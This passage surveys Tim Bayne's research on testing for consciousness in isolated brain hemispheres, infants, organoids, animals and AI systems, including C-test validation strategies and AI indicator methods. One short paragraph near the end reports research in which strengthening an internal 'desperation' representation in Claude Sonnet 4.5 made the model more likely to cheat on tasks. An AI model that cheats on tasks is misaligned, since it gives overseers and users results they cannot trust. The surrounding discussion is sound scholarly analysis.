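Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, doubt that this could settle the matter. They object that relying on such a measure reduces consciousness to a single dimension, a view Bayne himself has argued against. This objection seems wrong, because a test for whether consciousness is present need not rank everything that has it. Their other objection is harder to answer. Researchers set the threshold for the index using people who could report their experiences or show signs of awareness, and an island of awareness can do neither. If isolated cortex scored above the threshold, nobody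 could check whether the score indicated consciousness there too. The spectral exponent has the same problem.

A conscious isolated hemisphere would also conflict with the unity thesis Bayne defended in 2010, because one human animal would then have two streams of consciousness. Even an unconscious one raises a puzzle about global states. Asked in 2019 about animals that sleep with half the brain at a time, Bayne was not sure whether a global state belongs to a hemisphere or only to the whole organism. The same question arises for the children in the 2025 study, who were awake while part of their cortex was in something like deep sleep.

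### Infants

Babies can sense and act, but they cannot say what they feel or follow an instruction to imagine playing tennis. In "Consciousness in the cradle" (2023), Bayne, Joel Frohlich, Rhodri Cusack, Julia Moser and Lorina Naci distinguish two views of when consciousness begins. Late-onset theorists hold that it needs mental abilities that a child is unlikely to have before its first birthday. Early-onset theorists think it begins around birth, or even in the last three months of pregnancy.

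The paper examined when markers that accompany consciousness in adults first appear in development. One is the organisation of large brain networks, including the default-mode network. Others are attention and the ability to combine information from different senses, such as a voice and a moving mouth. Another is a brain response to surprising sounds. Researchers play a repeated pattern of tones and then break it, and in adults a late response to the break seems to depend on awareness of the pattern. Moser and others had found signs of a similar response before birth.

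Bayne and his co-authors concluded that recent evidence favours the early-onset view. No single marker would establish this, but the early appearance of several is some evidence for it. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* (2022) reports that by full-term birth babies already have key features of the circuitry that integrates information across the brain, although it must still change a lot to resemble an adult's. The connections between the thalamus and the cortex form around week 25 of pregnancy, according to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (2025), and many researchers consider them a foundation for consciousness.

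In 2003, Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes had tentatively argued that children become conscious later, between 12 and 15 months. They drew partly on higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. They also considered when children begin to show abilities that seem to require consciousness in adults, such as verbal communication and deliberate control of action.

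Someone who holds the late-onset view can reasonably reply that researchers validated the markers in adults, who already have all the abilities the view says are necessary. In a newborn, the same brain response might occur without any experience. The early-onset side can answer that the late date depends heavily on a theory most researchers do not hold, and that a group of markers that all suggest an early onset is better evidence than one disputed theory. This is the stronger argument, but it shows only that the early date is likely.

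Most researchers appear to agree with Bayne. For *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (2026), Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers questioned people at two conferences in 2025. Of the 247 who answered, 75% thought newborns are typically conscious and 9% thought they are not. Late pregnancy was the most popular starting point for consciousness, chosen by 44%, while about 19% chose some time after birth. Only 22% counted higher-order theories among the most promising. About 60% thought behavioural markers were among the best guides to infant consciousness, nearly as many said the same of neural markers, and 30% said it of theories. Just over a fifth of those registered for the conferences replied, so these figures are a rough guide to opinion in the field.

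### Neural organoids

Bayne is more sceptical about neural organoids, which he discussed alongside newborns on the podcast Many Minds (2024). Researchers grow these small cultures of brain cells from stem cells to study how the brain develops and what goes wrong in disease. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* (2025) describes some that have lived for more than nine months and grown cells that respond to light. Others have produced electrical activity somewhat like that of premature babies.

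In 2020 Bayne, Seth and Massimini listed organoids as possible islands of awareness, and expected them to become considerably more like developing brains. Many researchers doubt that organoids will be conscious any time soon, but *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* (2024) notes that several theories of consciousness suggest even existing organoids could be conscious.

James Croxford and Bayne argued against this in "The Case Against Organoid Consciousness" (2024). They focused on disembodied organoids, which have no senses and control no movement. Most organoids today are of this kind. They proposed two constraints on any adequate theory of consciousness, rather than relying on a single theory. The constraints are that consciousness depends on embodiment and that it depends on representation, meaning that a conscious state presents things as being a certain way. Disembodied organoids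 are poor candidates for consciousness on both grounds. When cells in a person's visual cortex fire, their activity can represent an edge or a colour because of how the cortex connects to the eyes and to action. It is hard to say what the same firing would represent in tissue that has never had such connections.

A dreamer has vivid experiences with almost no sensory input, but the dreamer's brain has spent years connected to a body and a world, so dreams may not be a counterexample. The same is true of an isolated hemisphere, so Colombo and colleagues warn that some arguments against consciousness in organoids do not apply to hemispherotomy patients.

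The argument depends on the two constraints, and someone who thinks the right internal activity is enough for consciousness will reject them. It also doesn't cover organoids that researchers connect to sensors or to devices the organoids can control. Croxford and Bayne accepted that some types of organoid call for caution, and at least part of their objection would not apply to an organoid that could sense and act.

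## Tests for consciousness in animals and AI systems

In 2018 Bayne told Monash University that questions about whether machines are conscious would become "increasingly acute" as machines grew more complex and responded to us more as people do. These questions are hard partly because the best evidence of consciousness in patients does not carry over to machines. A patient who imagines playing tennis when asked is probably conscious, but a chatbot's ability to follow instructions is very weak evidence that it is conscious.

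### What a C-test is

In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues proposed a general approach to testing for consciousness. They use "C-test" for any test meant to show whether a system is conscious, and they expect a collection of imperfect tests rather than one decisive test. They argue that a C-test shouldn't measure only intelligence or self-control unless there is evidence that the ability goes with consciousness.

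Their examples include covert command following, the perturbational complexity index and the brain's response to a broken pattern of tones. They also list four others:

| Test | What counts as passing | Developed for |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative comprehension | During a film clip, brain activity resembles that of healthy people following the story | Unresponsive patients |
| Sniff test | The patient inhales less when given a smell than when given plain air | Unresponsive patients |
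| Unlimited associative learning | The animal learns to link new combinations of stimuli across a gap in time, and can relearn when the links change | Nonhuman animals |
| AI consciousness test | An isolated AI system spontaneously develops ideas about inner experience and uses them correctly | AI systems |

The AI test has an obvious problem with today's chatbots, which have learned from huge amounts of human writing about feelings.

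Bayne and his co-authors compare tests for consciousness (C-tests) on four dimensions. The first is the target population, since a test that works on people may be useless for bees. The second is sensitivity, the share of conscious systems that pass, and the third is specificity, the share of non-conscious systems that fail. The fourth is rational confidence, which is how well the evidence supports the estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

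A test's sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly between populations. Command following is probably very specific but not very sensitive in patients, while the reverse is arguably true in some AI systems. Even in people its specificity may not be perfect, since some patients follow simple commands during absence seizures, brief epileptic episodes in which they seem to lose awareness. But they manage only well-practised movements, such as clenching a fist, and it is unclear whether they are fully unconscious.

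An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system is conscious, given that it passed, is

(prior × sensitivity) ÷ [(prior × sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − specificity)],

where the prior is the probability before the test.

| Invented figures | Patient | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.05 |
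| Probability after passing | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Probability after failing | 0.35 | 0.01 |

After a pass, the probability that the patient is conscious is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.012), or about 0.87. For the chatbot it is 0.0495 ÷ (0.0495 + 0.9025), or about 0.05, almost the same as before the test. The results differ because a conscious patient is ten times as likely to pass as an unconscious one, while a chatbot would nearly always pass either way. Even if the chatbot's prior had been 0.40, passing would have raised the probability only to 0.41.

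### How to validate a C-test

Researchers cannot measure a test's sensitivity without already knowing which systems are conscious, and if they knew that, they would not need the test. Bayne and colleagues consider three ways around this problem.

The redeployment strategy extends a test that people already accept. Doctors treat squeezing a hand on request as evidence of consciousness, so they should presumably treat imagining tennis on request the same way. This is sensible, but it assumes the accepted test is valid, and it cannot justify using the new test on a different population.

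The theory-based strategy starts from a theory of consciousness and tests for whatever consciousness requires according to that theory. Researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and the number seems to be growing. Most describe healthy adult humans, so it is often unclear what they imply about anything else. The strategy may also be circular, because researchers need to know which systems are conscious to check the theory.

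Bayne and his co-authors prefer the iterative natural kind strategy, which they compare to the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. They then built instruments that roughly agreed with those judgements, and eventually trusted the instruments enough to correct the judgements. Someone who comes in from the snow may find lukewarm water hot, but will believe the thermometer. Other judgements, such as that boiling water is hotter than ice, were not overturned.

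For consciousness, the equivalent of touch is what people can report. Researchers would begin with healthy adults and find several tests that agree with their reports and with each other. They would then try those tests on neighbouring populations, such as sedated people, brain-injured patients, infants and animals closely related to us, and add new tests suited to these groups. They would become more confident in tests that agree and less confident in any test that keeps disagreeing with the others, even when it is used on healthy adults. They would then apply the revised tests to less similar systems, including organoids, AI and xenobots (tiny artificial organisms built from animal cells).

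An individual may pass one test and fail another. For example, a patient might produce mental imagery on command but show no sign of following a film. Either the imagery result is a false positive or the film result is a false negative, and Bayne and his co-authors suggest asking which error is more likely given how both tests have performed in similar patients. They admit that good starting probabilities are hard to obtain, but think that having to state them at least makes people's assumptions explicit.

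How to measure similarity is also an open question. A newborn is closer in ancestry to an adult human than an octopus is, but an adult octopus might be closer on some measures of cognitive ability. Bayne and his co-authors hope that research on consciousness will eventually show which measures matter.

Bayne and his co-authors think the most pressing objection is that consciousness may have a different underlying nature in different kinds of system. If so, a search that begins with humans might find only human-like consciousness. They reply that any inquiry has to begin with agreed cases, and that there is no evidence so far of more than one underlying kind. They also point out that measures of brain complexity have worked well across sleep, anaesthesia and coma.

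The point about agreed cases seems right, but the others are weaker. A method tuned to human-like consciousness would be unlikely to find evidence of any other sort, so the lack of such evidence is not very reassuring. The success of the complexity measures is encouraging about humans, but the objection is mainly about systems that are nothing like humans.

### Where animals come in

In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (2024), Brown, Paul and Birch accepted the iterative strategy but thought its first phase should include a wide range of animals. The strategy relies on seeing which tests give similar results. Animals are good for this because researchers can apply many tests to many species, at different stages of life.

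They objected in particular to a chart of which tests could apply to which populations. It listed the perturbational complexity index as potentially applicable to AI and xenobots but not to birds, and rated covert command following as more promising for AI than for monkeys. The chart also left out nearly all the tests that animal researchers use. They considered the one animal test it included, unlimited associative learning, to be a theory about a package of abilities.

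Brown and her or his co-authors listed five groups of animal tests:

- learning that seems linked to consciousness, such as connecting two events separated by a gap in time
- weighing feelings against other information when making a decision
- signs of mental simulation, such as planning
- behaviour that suggests an animal is monitoring or reporting its own mental states
- dreamlike sleep, including the changing skin patterns of sleeping octopuses

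Researchers can combine many of these tests with methods that separate conscious from unconscious processing, such as showing an image too briefly for a person to notice it. A sceptic could say that the tests measure only learning or planning. Brown and colleagues answered that the complexity index has the same problem, since it might track wakefulness or coma rather than experience.

In their reply, *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues agreed that leaving animals until last would be a mistake, but denied having proposed it. They had grouped our close animal relatives with infants and unresponsive patients, and had placed AI further away. They said the chart was about where tests could be used and what the results might mean, not how populations should be ranked.

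The critics' reading was reasonable, however. According to its original caption, the chart followed a provisional order of validation, and the paper's summary recommended starting with difficult human cases before moving on to "nonhuman systems", which included animals, AI and organoids.

Bayne and colleagues were more persuasive about the need for some ranking. Scientists link rapid-eye-movement sleep to experience only because people woken from it report dreams, so even the octopus sleep test depends on human evidence. Unless every animal is conscious, including tiny, neuron-free placozoans, someone has to decide which animals to include at the start. The remaining dispute is mostly about how early to include animals such as octopuses and bees. There is a good case for including them early, as long as human reports remain the starting point.

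### Indicators in AI systems

Birch and Bayne soon wrote a paper together, with eighteen others: *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long, Bayne and colleagues, 2025). It grew out of a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others, which Bayne did not help write. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 team derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. The team concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

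Researchers using the method examine how an AI system works, because a system can imitate conscious behaviour without having any experience. They take a theory, work out which internal features it associates with consciousness, and check whether the system has these indicators. Each one they find changes the probability that the system is conscious.

Global workspace theory, for example, holds that humans and other animals have many specialised modules, for tasks such as seeing and hearing, which work in parallel and share information through a single system, as Scientific American's *If AI Becomes Conscious, Here's How We Can Tell* explains. A researcher would look for a similar arrangement in the AI.

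Chandaria and colleagues describe one such search, a 2026 study in which Gurnee and others found something like a workspace inside a current language model. A limited amount of information abruptly became available across the network. But this happened within a single pass through the network, so it did not establish that the model has the feedback loops that several theories require.

The method's working assumption is computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whether neurons or computer chips do it. If the view is false, an AI system could have every indicator and still experience nothing. Chandaria and his colleagues report that the 2025 group thinks the method can also accommodate other theories, but computational theories are the easiest to apply to AI.

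Butlin, Long, Bayne and their co-authors concluded that researchers can make meaningful progress in assessing AI systems for consciousness, because some influential theories of consciousness have implications for AI that they can investigate empirically. This conclusion concerns the method and leaves open how likely any given system is to be conscious.

Bayne's involvement in this paper is a little surprising, since its method is a form of the theory-based strategy, which he had considered less promising a year earlier. He may see no conflict, because the 2024 paper allowed researchers to combine strategies, and it will probably be a long time before the natural kind strategy can be applied to AI. The indicators are also compatible with his own views. They cover agency and embodiment, and his argument that disembodied organoids are poor candidates for consciousness would presumably also count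 against a chatbot without a body.

In 2026 Bayne and seven of the same co-authors published a follow-up letter, *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026). Mimicry is a particular problem with language models, because a system trained to reproduce human writing will talk about experience whether or not it has any.

Looking inside the system does not entirely remove the problem. Chandaria and his colleagues discuss research that found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. When researchers strengthened the representation of desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on tasks. But this representation also becomes active when the model processes a story about a desperate character. The model may have acquired it simply by learning to predict how people write about emotions.

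### Extending the natural kind strategy to AI

In *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, Koch (2026) raises two further problems for indicators, one of which is calibration. If a forecaster says there is a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them. Nobody can check a 20% probability of AI consciousness this way, because no AI systems are known to be conscious.

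The other problem is that even an indicator that worked perfectly in patients, infants and every animal might not mean the same thing in a computer. Computational functionalism would justify extending the indicator to an AI system that had the right functional organisation, but the indicator might detect only a superficial resemblance to that organisation.

Koch's proposal adapts the natural kind strategy by suggesting how to measure the distance between systems, based on what they are made of, how their parts affect one another, and how their activity unfolds over time. Organoids, brain-like computer chips and neurons connected to a simulated environment would be unlike a brain in different ways. Researchers could vary these features and check whether the indicators still agree.

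There would be less reason to trust the indicators in AI if they disagreed with one another. Agreement would mean they had passed a useful test, but Koch accepts that it would not prove they detect consciousness.

Chandaria and colleagues describe their work as a complement to the natural kind programme. Megan Peters, one of Bayne's 2024 co-authors, has since developed that programme into a statistical model. She separates what a population is really like from the distortion caused by using a test on a population it was not designed for. Chandaria's group instead asks how confident we should be that a particular system is conscious, given what we know now.

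Their answer depends on the level at which consciousness arises, which might be behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the way a living thing maintains itself, or its interaction with an environment. The model assigns a probability to each possibility and combines it with evidence about the system. For current language models, the illustrative results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and two people who agree on every fact about a chatbot could still end up near opposite ends of that range. The group warns that the range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an estimate from data.

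Bayne's close collaborators disagree about AI. Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (*Nature*, 2026) that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious. Fleming replied in *Unconscious by default?* (2026) that they define intelligence so broadly that nothing an AI system does could count as evidence against their view.

### Is consciousness a good scientific concept?

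In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (2026), an essay in the September *Scientific American* package on "impossible questions", Bayne writes from the field's annual meeting in Santiago, Chile, where about 500 researchers gathered and a main theme was whether babies, animals and AI systems are conscious. He thinks the field has made some progress on such questions but still cannot agree on how to answer them, and suggests that the word "consciousness" itself may be part of the problem.

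Researchers use "consciousness" to mean sentience, awareness or experience, depending on the discipline. One way to clarify the term is to point to clear examples, such as tasting a ripe strawberry. This approach leads to phenomenal consciousness, the concept Bayne has used throughout his career. But he notes that many languages seem to have lacked this concept. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued in 1988 that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the 17th century had no synonym for "consciousness". In Mapudungun, an Indigenous language of Chile, the word *rakizuam* partly overlaps in meaning but also includes an awareness of depending on other people and the natural world.

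Bayne admits that this settles nothing, since those languages had no word for quarks either. But it gives us reason to doubt that the study of other minds must start with consciousness. A good scientific concept groups things that share an underlying nature. He thinks "consciousness" may do that, but that it may also group unrelated things or separate related ones.

Bayne's iterative strategy can correct a bad test, but it assumes that good tests all measure the same thing. That assumption may fail if consciousness is not a natural kind. Tests that give the same results in humans might then give conflicting results in octopuses or AI systems without any of them being faulty, and there might be no single answer to whether a chatbot is conscious.
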